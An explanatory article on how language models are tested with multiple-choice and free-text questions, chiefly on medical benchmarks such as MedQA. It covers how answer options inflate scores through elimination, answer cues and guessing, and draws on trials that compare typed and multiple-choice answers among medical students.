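# Multiple-choice and free-text tests of language models: elimination, answer cues and the grading of biomedical answers

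## Multiple-choice and free-text tests of language models

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Researchers test the knowledge of each new model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, and compare models by the percentage they answer correctly. Most benchmark questions are multiple choice, where the model is given a question with several possible answers and picks one. In a free-text test, it is given only the question and has to write the answer itself. A model can do well in one format and badly in the other, because it can pick an answer from a list without being able to come up with it.

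The vocabulary comes from educational testing, and one small question is enough to introduce it.

> Which blood test best confirms iron deficiency in an otherwise healthy adult?
>
> (A) serum ferritin (B) serum sodium (C) prothrombin time (D) blood urea nitrogen

The sentence at the top is the stem, the text of the question without its answers. The four tests are the options. Serum ferritin is the key, the option that counts as correct, and the other three are distractors. A model that picks letters at random will be right 25% of the time on average, and any score on such questions has to be compared with this chance level. A free-text answer is what the model writes after seeing only the stem.

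### How a model takes the test

The MMLU benchmark is an example of the older procedure. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) began each prompt with a line saying that multiple-choice questions on a given subject would follow. They then added up to five solved examples and the new question, and ended with the word "Answer:". A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the researchers compared its probabilities for "A", "B", "C" and "D" and took the highest as its choice, without requiring the model to write a reply. Three smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, scored around 25%, no better than guessing. The largest scored 43.9%.

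Later tests let the model write out intermediate steps, called its reasoning trace, before it chooses. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions*, did this in two stages. They asked the model to think step by step and "walk through all the choices in detail", then gave the whole text back to it and asked for a letter. This instruction encourages elimination, because a model that goes through every option will naturally give reasons to reject some of them.

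When a model writes out its reasoning, the grader also has to find the chosen letter in the response. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) graded the benchmark *MMLU-Pro* with a program that searches the response for a phrase such as "answer is (C)", tries a second pattern if the first fails, and picks an option at random if both fail. An unreadable answer therefore still earns about a tenth of a mark on average, because most of the questions have ten options. Writing out the steps raised the score of GPT-4o, the best model they tested, by 19% on MMLU-Pro, but tended to lower scores on the older MMLU.

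Those models wrote traces because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained models, called reasoning models, to write out intermediate steps before answering, and Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) note in *From Small to Large* that current models do so unprompted. In a multiple-choice test, such a model can refer to the options throughout these steps.

Nananukul and Kejriwal gave their models the same medical questions in both formats. When the options were present, they extracted the chosen letter and compared it with the key. When the options were withheld, the model wrote a free-text answer, and a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, decided whether it meant the same as the stored correct answer (the reference answer). This kind of grading, one of several, is called answer matching. Comparing medical phrases takes judgement that comparing letters does not, and a program that looks for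 identical wording would fail many correct answers.

### What the benchmarks contain

Four of the benchmarks that recur in this literature are medical. One of them, MedQA-USMLE, consists of questions from real and mock United States medical licensing exams. A question typically describes a patient in a paragraph, then asks about diagnosis or treatment. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, collected 12,723 of these questions in English and set aside 1,273 for testing. To comply with fair-use law, they deleted one wrong option at random from each question, leaving four options.

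MedMCQA (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is larger, with about 193,000 four-option questions from real and mock Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. The questions cover 21 subjects and are much shorter, with stems averaging about 13 words.

MedBullets has only 308 questions, in the style of the later steps of the US medical licensing exam. Chen and colleagues collected them from posts on X between April 2022 and December 2023. The dataset comes in four-option and five-option versions.

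Jin, Dhingra and colleagues (2019) built *PubMedQA* from research articles whose titles are questions, such as whether statins before bypass surgery reduce atrial fibrillation. The test-taker must answer yes, no or maybe using the abstract without its conclusion. Experts labelled 1,000 of these questions. Because "yes" is the most common answer, a program that always gave it would score 55.2%, which is a more sensible baseline than the 33% expected from random guessing.

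The other four cover more than clinical medicine. MMLU has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. Students collected the questions from freely available sources, including practice exams. MMLU-Pro, its harder successor, has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines. Wang and colleagues removed MMLU questions that most of eight small models answered correctly, added problems from other sources, and used GPT-4-Turbo to write extra distractors, raising the number of options to ten. Experts then removed some faulty options, leaving an average of 9.47 per question and a chance level slightly above 10%.

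GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would help little. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that experts in the relevant field scored 65%, while skilled outsiders with unrestricted web access and more than half an hour per question on average scored 34%. The Diamond subset contains the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong.

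WMDP-Bio is a safety benchmark of four-option questions about knowledge close to what someone would need to make a biological weapon, without the most sensitive details. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,520 biology questions, but *RippleBench* (2025) reports 1,273, which is also the size of the MedQA test set.

### Why multiple choice became the standard

Multiple-choice tests are older than computers. In 1914, the educator Frederick Kelly finished a doctoral thesis on how much teachers' marks vary. According to Davidson, in *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, Kelly complained that marking depended too heavily on the teacher's subjective judgement and took too much of the teacher's time. Both problems mattered more as enrolment grew. American secondary schools had 200,000 pupils in 1890 and more than 1.5 million by Kelly's day, according to The Japan Times'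 *model t testing in the internet age* (2011).

Kelly's remedy was a reading test with predetermined answers, which the Kansas state printing plant issued as *The Kansas silent reading test* (1915). Hack Education's *multiple choice testing machines* (2015) describes how whole groups of pupils could take the timed test at once without writing a sentence, and how a marker needed only to look down the page to grade it. Scanning machines later took over the marking.

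People who build benchmarks for language models have Kelly's problem on a larger scale, with thousands of answers to mark for every new model. Hendrycks and colleagues decided against testing free writing because it is hard to evaluate and had no standard metric. Five years later, in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave much the same reasons why multiple choice had lasted: marking is fast, objective and easy to automate, while human experts are too slow and expensive.

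Even critics of multiple-choice tests defend them as a screening tool. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) argue that medical multiple-choice scores mislead, yet they call the format practical and scalable for comparing models. They consider a good score necessary, but not sufficient, evidence of medical knowledge. The medical AI researcher Qiao Jin writes in an undated blog post that a model that cannot get 60% on MedQA should not go on to any clinical evaluation, just as a student who fails the licensing exam doesn't get to treat patients. Li and colleagues interpret WMDP scores similarly, saying that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but that a high score does not show that a model is dangerous.

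This defence seems reasonable as long as some models fail, which can no longer be assumed on MedQA. Nananukul and Kejriwal tested fourteen models on it in September 2026. The weakest, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, scored 67.5%, and the two best reached 94.7%, so all fourteen would have passed a 60% threshold. Jin foresaw this and suggested that the field would need new, harder multiple-choice sets to do the same job quickly and cheaply.

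### Routes to a correct letter

A model can arrive at answer A in the ferritin question in several ways, which is a problem when its score is used for more than screening.

- It can derive the answer. Ferritin is the protein in which the body stores iron, and its level in the blood falls when stores run low. Inflammation can push the level up and hide a deficiency, but that is unlikely in an otherwise healthy adult. A model that puts these facts together would have named the test with no list in front of it.
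- It can recognise the answer. The model would not have thought of ferritin unprompted, but when "serum ferritin" turns up among the options it connects the word with iron.
- It can eliminate the rest. Sodium has to do with salt and water balance, prothrombin time measures clotting, and blood urea nitrogen reflects how the kidneys are working. A model that knows this much can reject three options and be left with ferritin, without any idea what ferritin is.
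- It can read an answer cue, a feature of the options that points to the key without the knowledge that the question is meant to test. The key may be the longest option, say, or the odd one out.
- It can remember the item. Benchmarks are public and many websites copy them, so the question may have been in the model's training text along with its answer.
- It can guess, at odds of one in four. Guessing mixes easily with elimination: after rejecting two distractors, a model is down to a coin toss.

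Nananukul and Kejriwal point out that a model can reach a correct answer through reasoning, recognition or memory. These imply very different clinical ability, but the percentage score does not distinguish between them. Reading the model's explanation is of limited help because, as Jin observes, models sometimes choose the right option with a flawed rationale.

Researchers can test for the simplest answer cues mechanically. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, sets out five rules for choosing an answer without a model. One picks the longest option, and the others pick the shortest, the one that shares the most words with the question stem, the one least like the other options, and the one most like them. If several options tie, the rule gets a proportional share of the mark.

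Most of the rules fail on the ferritin question. Blood urea nitrogen is the longest option and the only one that shares a word with the stem ("blood"). Serum sodium is the shortest. Prothrombin time and blood urea nitrogen tie as the odd ones out, because neither shares a word with any other option. Only the rule of choosing the most typical option beats blind guessing. It ties between the two "serum" tests, which resemble each other, and so scores a half, against a quarter for guessing.

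By that standard the question is fairly free of cues, but it has one that the rules miss because they compare whole words. "Ferritin" contains the Latin root for iron, which also gives the metal its chemical symbol, Fe. Someone who knew school chemistry but no medicine could use that root to match the key to the stem. Whether to call this recognition or cue-reading is partly a matter of taste, but anyone who links ferritin with iron can get the question right without knowing how to diagnose iron deficiency.

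### The same question without its options

Removing the four options rules out most of these ways of reaching the correct answer. The model can no longer eliminate options, compare their wording or recognise the word "ferritin" on the page, and its chance of guessing blindly and being right falls from one in four to almost nothing. It can still derive the answer, or recall it if it stored the answer together with the stem. A free-text test therefore does not protect against a benchmark that has leaked into the training data.

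Chandak and colleagues show an MMLU-Pro question that DeepSeek v3 answers correctly when it sees the options but incorrectly when it sees the question without them. They suggest that the model may have spotted the odd one out, though one example is not enough to establish how it chose its answer.

Removing the options also makes the question harder, because "best" now means the best of all blood tests rather than the best of four, three of which are clearly wrong. A model has to weigh ferritin against real competitors that were not among the options, such as serum iron or transferrin saturation. This is arguably the question that a doctor faces.

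Free-text answers are also harder to mark. "Ferritin", "plasma ferritin level" and "a low serum ferritin" should all count as correct. "Iron studies" is less clear, because doctors use the phrase for a panel of tests that usually includes ferritin. "Transferrin saturation" does not match the reference answer, but doctors do use this test when they suspect iron deficiency, so a grader has to decide how to mark it.

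The ferritin stem can be answered without its options because it specifies the kind of answer required. Other stems must be rewritten first. Cocchieri and colleagues had a model rewrite the final sentence of each question, so that, for example, "which step" lets a heart muscle cell relax became "what" lets it relax. The correct answer was the efflux of calcium ions. They discarded questions that could not be converted reliably because they depended on the wording of the options. Without its options, a stem such as "Which of the following is true of ferritin?" is under-specified, meaning that it has no single correct answer. Hundreds of answers would be correct, so a model that gives a true statement about ferritin other than the one in the key has made no mistake.

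## What answer options add to a question, in theory

Removing the options from a question changes the task as well as its difficulty. Chandak and colleagues describe the change formally. Let S be the set of all possible written responses to a question, and let C be the subset of correct ones. For the ferritin stem, C contains every acceptable wording of "serum ferritin". Marking a free-text answer means deciding whether it belongs to C.

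That decision is trivial if C has one member, because a program can compare two strings of text. It is still manageable in much of mathematics, where an answer can take endless forms (1/2, 0.5, 2/4) but fixed rules show that they are equal. In ordinary language, nobody can list all the acceptable wordings in advance. Multiple choice avoids this problem by showing the model one member of C, the key, along with a few distractors from outside C.

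However, the model now only has to tell one member of C from three particular non-members, rather than find a member of C among all possible responses. Any difference between that member and the non-members is enough, including one unrelated to iron.

### Selecting, verifying and generating

Chandak and colleagues compare the difficulty of three tasks by imagining a perfect solver for each. A perfect selector, given a question and several options, always picks the one correct option. A perfect verifier, given a question and one proposed answer, always judges correctly whether the answer is right. A perfect generator, given only the question, always produces a correct answer. If the solver for one task could also do another, the first task is at least as hard as the second.

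By this standard, verifying is at least as hard as selecting. A verifier can check each of the four options and choose the one that passes. A selector cannot do a verifier's job, because it would pick an option even if all four were wrong.

Whether generating an answer is harder than verifying one depends on the question. If a question has only one correct answer, apart from differences of wording, a generator can verify a proposed answer by producing its own and comparing the two. A verifier can generate an answer only by trying strings until one passes, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. But the search gets shorter as C gets larger. Drawing responses at random takes S/C attempts on average (counting the members of each set), or ten if a tenth of all responses are correct. Generating can even be easier than verifying. For example, it is easy to draw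 two networks with different structures by giving them different numbers of links, but it can be hard to tell whether two large networks drawn by someone else have the same structure.

Exam questions tend to have few correct answers, so selection should be the easiest task for real models too. Chandak and colleagues tested this on MMLU-Pro with Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. In the verification test, the model saw one option at a time and scored only if it accepted the key and rejected every distractor. Selection scores were clearly the highest. Verification and generation scores were close together, with the smaller models worse at verifying. An earlier Qwen family showed the same pattern on hard mathematics problems. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had nearly solved both benchmarks when measured by selection, but even the 32-billion-parameter models reached only about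 60% when they had to generate answers.

The gap between selection and verification is partly due to the scoring. A model that judged each option correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right on only about 60% of ten-option questions. In selection, it would only need to rank the key highest, even if it considered all ten options improbable or several of them acceptable.

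### What an options-only score can establish

If any difference between the key and the distractors can help, it is useful to know how large those differences are. Chandak and colleagues trained a classifier to find the key from the options alone and describe its accuracy as a lower bound on how separable the options are.

Suppose that 60% of a benchmark's keys are longer than 40 characters, but only 40% of its distractors are. Someone who saw single options, half of them keys, and called every long one a key and every short one a distractor would be right 60% of the time. The gap between the two groups under this rule is 20 percentage points. Rules based on units, grammar or some combination of features that no person would think of might give larger gaps. The largest gap that any rule could give is the total variation distance between keys and distractors. It is 0 if the two groups are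 indistinguishable and 1 if some rule separates them perfectly.

The length rule proves that the distance in this benchmark is at least 0.2, but the distance may be larger, because a better rule may exist. Any trained classifier also gives only a lower bound, apart from sampling error. On MMLU-Pro, for instance, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found the key in 23% of cases when Chandak and colleagues simply prompted it with the options, and in 41% after they trained it to find the key. The options were the same both times, so the 23% underestimated the cues in them, and the 41% may too.

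A high options-only score therefore proves that the options contain cues, but a low score does not rule them out. Neither score shows what a model does when it can also read the stem. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might not use an available shortcut. The difference between the ordinary score and the options-only score is therefore not a measure of knowledge.

### The correction for guessing

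The benefit of blind guessing is easier to calculate. Suppose a model knows a share F of the answers and picks at random among k options on the remaining questions. It gets all of the first group right and one in k of the second, so its expected score is

F + (1 − F)/k.

Educational testers have long used this reasoning in reverse, to estimate F from a score. Someone who guesses on every four-option question gets one right for every three wrong, so a marker can estimate the number of lucky guesses by dividing the number of wrong answers by three, then subtract that estimate from the score. With k options, the deduction is 1/(k − 1) of a mark for each wrong answer. With two options, the corrected score is right answers minus wrong answers, a rule that dates from 1920 according to the review *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*. For the five-option questions common in medical exams,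 the deduction is a quarter of a mark, as in the simulations in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*.

Some AI benchmarks use the same correction. Questions in *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand audiovisual art, have varying numbers of options, which makes raw percentages hard to compare. A right answer therefore scores 1 and a wrong answer to a four-option question scores −1/3, so that random guessing averages zero.

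Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, worked in the other direction. They had free-text scores as well as multiple-choice scores, so they could ask how far the options had helped beyond luck. They call the answer exploitation, E. If M is a model's accuracy with the options and F its accuracy without them, then

E = (M − 1/k) − F × (k − 1)/k.

The first term is the multiple-choice score above chance. The second is the free-text score, scaled down because a model gains nothing from guessing on questions it can already answer. Multiplying out and regrouping gives

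E = M − [F + (1 − F)/k],

which is the observed score minus the score that knowledge plus blind guessing would produce.

Exploitation (E) includes every kind of help that the options provide, whether or not it resembles cheating. E rises by the same amount whether a model rejects three distractors because it knows what they measure, picks the longest option, or makes a small calculation error and then picks the nearest number in the list.

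### A worked example

The twelve models in the main comparison by Nananukul and Kejriwal averaged 50.9% in free text and 82.3% on the same medical questions with four options. Guessing at random on the 49.1% of questions they missed in free text should add a quarter of those, or 12.3 points, bringing the score to 63.2%. The observed average with options is 19.1 points higher than this prediction.

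If the models selected every answer that they could produce, the other 31.4 points of their multiple-choice score came from the 49.1% of questions that they could not answer in free text. They would have got about 64% of those questions right. Blind guessing would give 25%, and always eliminating two distractors and then guessing between the remaining options would give only 50%.

The old correction for guessing would not have accounted for most of this. It converts a score of 82.3% into an estimate that the models knew 76.4% of the answers, about 1.5 times as many as they could produce without answer options.

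The same calculation for three of the twelve models, with all figures in per cent except the excess, which is in percentage points:

| | Free text (F) | Predicted with guessing | Observed with options | Excess (E) | Success on questions not answered freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of twelve models | 50.9 | 63.2 | 82.3 | 19.1 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 65.9 | 74.4 | 89.8 | 15.4 | 70 |
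| MedGemma 4B (Google, medical) | 38.8 | 54.1 | 78.8 | 24.7 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 30.1 | 47.6 | 62.8 | 15.2 | 47 |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B have almost the same excess, although GPT-5.6 Luna was far better at picking answers that it could not produce. This happens because E equals (1 − F) × (r − 1/k), where r is the success rate in the last column. A strong model misses fewer questions in free text, so there are fewer on which the options can help it. Raman and colleagues had this problem with OpenAI's o3, which scored 77.34% in free text. On four-option questions, its E could not have exceeded 17 points even with a perfect multiple-choice score, and they note that its tendency to exploit options is hard to diagnose. E is a reasonable measure of how much the options inflate a score, but a poor way to rank models by how well they use options.

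### How far to trust the 64%

The calculation assumes that a model always selects the correct answer if it could have produced it without the options. Raman and colleagues provide some evidence on this from a test in which models answered freely, then saw the options and had to choose one. The share of cases in which a model answered correctly and then chose wrongly ranged from under 1% for Llama-3-8B to 67.5% for Qwen2.5-32B. The highest figures probably have more to do with forcing an immediate one-letter reply than with what the models knew. If models do sometimes fail to select correct answers that they could have produced, the 64% is too low. For example, if they selected only 95% of those answers, they must have got 69% of the other questions right to reach the same total.

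If the grader wrongly rejected good free-text answers, that would be a bigger problem, because it would make the 64% too high. For coin flips between two options to explain the multiple-choice result, the true free-text score would have to be 64.6%, which means that about 28% of the rejected answers should have been accepted. For blind guessing to explain it, that share would have to be more than half.

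The grader is unlikely to make errors that often. Nananukul and Kejriwal had a licensed veterinarian review 50 of its verdicts, and the veterinarian agreed with all 25 rejections. That sample is small, but finding no errors in it would be surprising if much more than 11% of rejections were wrong.

Some stems may be too vague to answer fairly without their options, and the veterinarian's comparison of answers with the key would not reveal this. Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld the options from all 2,576 questions in three benchmarks, including one whose stem reads "In mandibular primary second molar the true statement is". Chandak and colleagues removed more than half of the questions from general benchmarks because they depended on their options. The share may well be smaller in medicine, since licensing-exam questions are usually more specific and most call for a diagnosis or a treatment.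 Still, some of the 19.1 points must come from options that clarified the question.

The guessing formula also assumes that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses blindly. One can use the formula as a baseline without accepting this assumption, which testing specialists have long disbelieved. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called it "usually totally implausible". *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* lists partial knowledge and the ability to eliminate one or more options among the factors that weaken it. One would expect a positive E from any test-taker who knows something about a question but not enough to answer it.

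### The arithmetic of elimination

Partial knowledge can raise a multiple-choice score by ruling out wrong options. On a four-option question, rejecting one distractor raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/4 to 1/3, rejecting two raises it to 1/2, and rejecting all three leaves only the correct answer.

A simple model shows how much knowledge of this kind a 64% success rate would take. Suppose that a test-taker never recognises a key and never rejects one by mistake, but spots each distractor as wrong with probability d, independently of the others, and then guesses among whatever is left. Averaging over the possible numbers of surviving distractors gives a success rate of

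(1 + d + d² + d³)/4.

If d is 0, the success rate is 25%, the same as blind guessing. If d is 0.5, it is 47%, the figure for Llama 3.1 8B in the table. If d is 0.7, it is 63%, close to the average of the twelve models. Spotting about seven in ten distractors would therefore be enough to explain the whole result, without recognising a single correct answer. Elimination is much less effective when there are more options. With ten, the same ability gives a success rate of only 32%.

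The models could have reached 64% without eliminating options, by recognising the correct answer in about half of the cases and guessing blindly in the rest, by using cues, or by some mixture of these. A comparison with free text cannot show which method they used, because removing the options prevents all of them.

Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, propose a way to separate elimination from recognition. They pool the options from several questions that share a topic or a passage, and ask the model to match each question with its answer. A model that recognises the correct answer should score as well as before, provided that no other option in the list also answers the question. A model that picked the correct answer as the least implausible of four options now has many more to reject. Eltahir and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the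 elimination credit.

The name slightly overstates the role of elimination, because some of the loss comes from fewer lucky guesses. A model that recognised half of the answers and guessed blindly on the rest would score 62.5% with four options and 52.5% with twenty, a loss of ten percentage points, even though it never eliminated an option.

### Whether elimination is reasoning

In its strict form, elimination is a valid argument called a disjunctive syllogism. If one of A, B, C and D is correct, and B, C and D are not, then A must be correct. Rejecting the three distractors in the ferritin question also takes medical knowledge.

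Some exams reward that knowledge directly. In elimination testing, students mark the options they believe are wrong. Under the usual scoring described in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, a student gains 1/(n − 1) of a mark for each distractor eliminated, where n is the number of options, and loses a full mark for eliminating the key. A student who eliminates only two of the three distractors in the ferritin question gets two thirds of a mark. On an ordinary test, that student would have to guess between the two remaining options and would get either a full mark or none.

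Elimination is often looser than the syllogism. A model may reject an option because it seems less likely than the others, without knowing that it is wrong. When a stem asks for the "best" test, the other options may be worse without being false. A model may also reject an option for poor reasons. In an experiment in *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), models that process both images and text scored lower when they had to reject three options than when they chose one directly.

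But even the strict form relies on the premise that one of the four options is correct, which the model knows from the test format and not from medicine. Suppose the question-writer had replaced serum ferritin with serum fructosamine, a measure of blood sugar control. A model that had never heard of either test could reject the other three options for the same sound reasons and choose fructosamine. That answer would be wrong, because the list would no longer contain the right one. Elimination therefore shows what a model knows about the distractors, but not that it knows anything about the answer it chooses.

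Doctors use elimination, but they have to generate the options themselves, with no guarantee that the right one is among them. When a patient is always tired, doctors think of possible causes and rule them out with questions and tests. Ruling out every cause but one establishes the last one only if the list was complete. A doctor who considers iron deficiency, an underactive thyroid and depression, and correctly rules out the first two, will still reach the wrong diagnosis if the patient has sleep apnoea.

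## Studies of human examinees

Medical educators argued about this difference between exams and practice long before anyone tested a language model. The National Board of Medical Examiners (NBME), an American body that produces licensing exams, introduced multiple-choice questions in the 1950s. Some state medical boards objected and stopped recognising its exams, as Mee, Pandian and colleagues (2023) recount in *An experimental comparison of multiple-choice and short-answer questions on a high-stakes test*. Researchers have since measured how much the options help by giving people the same questions with and without them.

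### The cueing effect

The cueing effect is the influence of the options on an examinee's answer. Cueing is positive when the options lead to a correct answer that the examinee could not have produced, and negative when a distractor draws the examinee away from a correct one. In practice, researchers record positive cueing whenever a student misses a question in free text but gets it right with options, so the count includes lucky guesses.

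Newble, Baxter and Elmslie (1979), in *A comparison of multiple-choice tests and free-response tests*, tested students and doctors on the same content in both formats. All groups scored higher on the multiple-choice tests, and the gap was larger for junior and weaker students than for competent doctors. As with language models, this may be because weaker examinees miss more questions without options, so there are more questions on which options can help them.

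In *Validity of very short answer versus single best answer questions*, Sam, Hameed and colleagues (2016) had 266 medical students type answers to 15 questions and then choose answers to the same questions from a list. On every question, more students chose the right answer than typed it. One question described a patient with suspected diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes in which acids called ketones build up in the blood. Only 42 students typed that they would test for ketones, but another 165 chose that test when they saw it listed.

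Sam, Westacott and colleagues (2019) used the same design in a larger study, *Comparing single-best-answer and very-short-answer questions*, which tested 1,417 volunteers from 20 British medical schools. Students scored 21 percentage points higher on the 50 questions when they were given options. On average, 42.7% of the students who typed a wrong answer to a question then picked the correct answer from five options, compared with the 20% expected from blind guessing.

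The comparable figure for the twelve language models above was about 64%, with 25% expected from guessing. The models therefore seem to have gained more from the options than the students did, but the two groups answered different questions, and the models' figure is inferred from average scores. For a fair comparison, people and models would have to answer the same questions, as they did for the FreeMedQA benchmark.

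### Trials of very-short-answer questions

The typed questions in these British studies are called very-short-answer questions. The student reads an ordinary stem and types up to about five words. A computer accepts any answer on a prepared list, and an examiner reviews the rest and adds any correct ones to the list. The examiner judges identical answers only once. When Sam and colleagues asked their 266 students to interpret a heart tracing, the examiners had 19 different answers to consider and accepted seven variants of "pericarditis".

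Students who type an answer and then see the options have had two attempts at the question, which could explain some of the improvement. Two trials randomised the order, so comparing only the test that each group took first removes the effect of a second attempt. Sam, Field and colleagues (2018), in *Very-short-answer questions*, divided 299 students into a group that typed first and a group that chose first. van Wijk, Janse and colleagues (2023), in *Use of very short answer questions compared to multiple choice questions*, did the same with 375 students on two Leiden courses whose teachers had little experience of the format.

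Mee and colleagues placed converted licensing-exam questions in a real internal medicine exam that usually counted towards students' grades. No student saw the same question in both formats, and an average of 176 students answered each typed question.

The table gives the average scores from the three trials. Those for the 2018 trial are the figures that van Wijk and colleagues cite.

| Trial | Students | Typed answers (%) | With options (%) | Gap (points) |
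|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Very-short-answer questions* | 299 | 52.4 | 69.7 | 17.3 |
| van Wijk and colleagues, first-year course | 216 | 57.0 | 71.2 | 14.2 |
| van Wijk and colleagues, second-year course | 159 | 51.6 | 70.0 | 18.4 |
| Mee and colleagues | about 176 per typed question | 65 | 80 | 15 |

The order of the two formats made a large difference. First-year students in Leiden who saw the options first scored 72.3% on the typed questions, about the same as their multiple-choice score, while those who typed first scored 57.0%. Reading the options had evidently given many students the answers, so a study in which everyone took the multiple-choice test first could have missed the cueing effect.

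Students in these trials usually scored higher on multiple-choice questions than on typed answers, but not always. In *Very short answer questions vs. multiple choice questions in health professions education*, Sher, Arshad and colleagues (2026) pooled six groups of students from three studies and found a significant advantage for multiple choice only after excluding one study in which students did better on typed answers. The remaining five groups came from two studies, one of them the Leiden trial.

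Blind guessing explains little of the gap in the NBME trial. Blind guesses would fall evenly across the options, so the least popular distractor should receive about as many of them as the key. On average, only 1% of students chose that distractor, which suggests that luck accounted for about one point of the 15-point gap.

Mee and colleagues found that 13 of their 71 scored questions were easier without options. The most popular distractors on these 13 were not significantly more popular than those on the other questions, which does not support the usual explanation that such questions have one very tempting distractor.

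Typed tests also tended to be more reliable, meaning that students who did well on some questions were more likely to do well on the others. Reliability is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which normally runs from 0 to 1. On the first-year course in Leiden, it was 0.74 for typed answers and 0.57 for multiple choice. On the second-year course, it was 0.87 and 0.83. Mee and colleagues suggest that typed tests may be more reliable because their questions are harder, rather than because of the format itself. A question separates students best when about half of them get it right, and in their simulations, making questions harder could improve reliability by a similar amount.

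### Marking time and disputed answers

Free-text answers took little time to mark. In Sam and colleagues' 2018 trial, examiners needed an average of 96 seconds to review all the students' answers to a question. Marking in the 20-school study took 24.5 hours of clinicians' time, or 1.25 seconds per answer, at an estimated cost of £2,655.

Disputed answers took longer. In Leiden, a teacher initially spent a little over two minutes per question reviewing 308 students' answers, and about as long consulting colleagues and replying to comments. One question took more than 11 minutes. The next year, when there were more questions, consultation time fell to an average of 36 seconds per question.

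In the NBME trial, four nurse practitioners and physician assistants marked every answer independently, using rubrics that three physicians had written. All four agreed on 90% of the distinct answers, and the physicians decided the rest. The physicians had already set aside 29 of the 100 questions as too ambiguous without options. For instance, a question might ask for the best next step in diagnosis, and only the options would show that the examiners wanted a laboratory test.

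These questions had been professionally edited and had already appeared in the licensing exam, which is also the source of many MedQA questions. If a similar share of benchmark stems is under-specified, the 64% estimated for language models may be too high, although an answer to an ambiguous question can still be plainly wrong.

### How students use the options

Scores alone don't show how the options help. Sam, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking differently*, asked 21 final-year students to explain how they had answered multiple-choice and typed-answer questions. The students used the options in 77% of their multiple-choice answers. They relied on buzzwords more often than in typed answers (33% against 17%) and picked out the key features of the case less often (23% against 38%).

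One student went through the options deciding which to rule out. Another, who was asked only for a test, was unsure of the diagnosis until one option, serum electrophoresis (which separates the proteins in blood), suggested multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. In one case the options seem to have made students do worse. When asked for a drug for ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease, four of the eight students who typed an answer were right, while all 13 who chose from a list were wrong.

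Still, students in both formats most often formed a hypothesis and tested it against the facts of the case. They did this in 82% of typed answers and 74% of multiple-choice answers, so they seem to have used the options more to supplement medical reasoning than to replace it. The sample was small, and students' later explanations may not match what they were thinking at the time.

### Test-wiseness and item-writing rules

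Test-wiseness is the skill of using a test's format and wording to find answers without the knowledge being tested. A badly written version of the ferritin question shows what a test-wise student looks for.

> To confirm iron deficiency, a doctor should order an
>
> (A) sodium test (B) clotting test that is always abnormal (C) iron-storage protein test, such as serum ferritin (D) urea test

Only C fits the grammar of the stem. It is also the longest option and repeats the word "iron". The word "always" counts against B, because few things in medicine are always true.

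Testing specialists have written rules to keep such cues out. Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez (2002), in *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment*, checked 31 guidelines against 27 textbooks and 27 research studies and reviews. One guideline, which the online summary *Haladyna (2002)* reproduces, warns against six kinds of clue:

- absolute words such as "always" and "never"
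- options that echo words in the stem
- grammar that fits only the key
- a conspicuous key
- pairs or triplets of options that point to the key
- absurd options

Other guidelines tell writers to make every distractor plausible and base distractors on students' typical errors. The University of Hamburg's *Avoidance of Cues* adds that the key should not have the most elements in common with the other options. This cue can arise when a writer creates distractors by changing one part of the key at a time. The same cue narrowed the original ferritin question to two "serum" tests.

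Teachers often break these rules. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* reports an audit of 1,925 exam questions from 50 teachers. Only 28.8% of the questions had no flaws. Among the multiple-choice questions, 15.4% contained grammatical clues, and the key was the longest option in 20.6%. With four options of random length, the key would be the longest in 25% of questions, so the 20.6% figure does not show that length was a useful cue.

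In *Do item-writing flaws reduce examinations psychometric quality?*, 55.8% of questions were flawed, but negative wording and careless use of "none of the above" tended to make questions harder. The share of flawed questions therefore does not measure how much test-wiseness raises scores.

### The case for multiple choice

Haladyna (2022), in *Creating multiple-choice items for testing student learning*, still recommends multiple choice for classroom tests because it can sample a whole course, give reliable scores and save time. It saves the most time when it replaces an elaborate format. Norcini (1985) compared multiple choice with patient management problems, which simulate a case on paper. Both seemed to test much the same clinical competence, but multiple choice was more efficient and reliable.

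Very short answers narrow the difference. Students in the NBME trial took an average of 105 seconds to type an answer and 83 seconds to choose one, or about 34 and 43 questions an hour. The extra questions can make up for the lower reliability of multiple choice. In the 20-school study, reliability was 0.73 for typed answers and 0.69 for multiple choice. Mee and colleagues calculated that the multiple-choice figure would rise to 0.74 with equal testing time.

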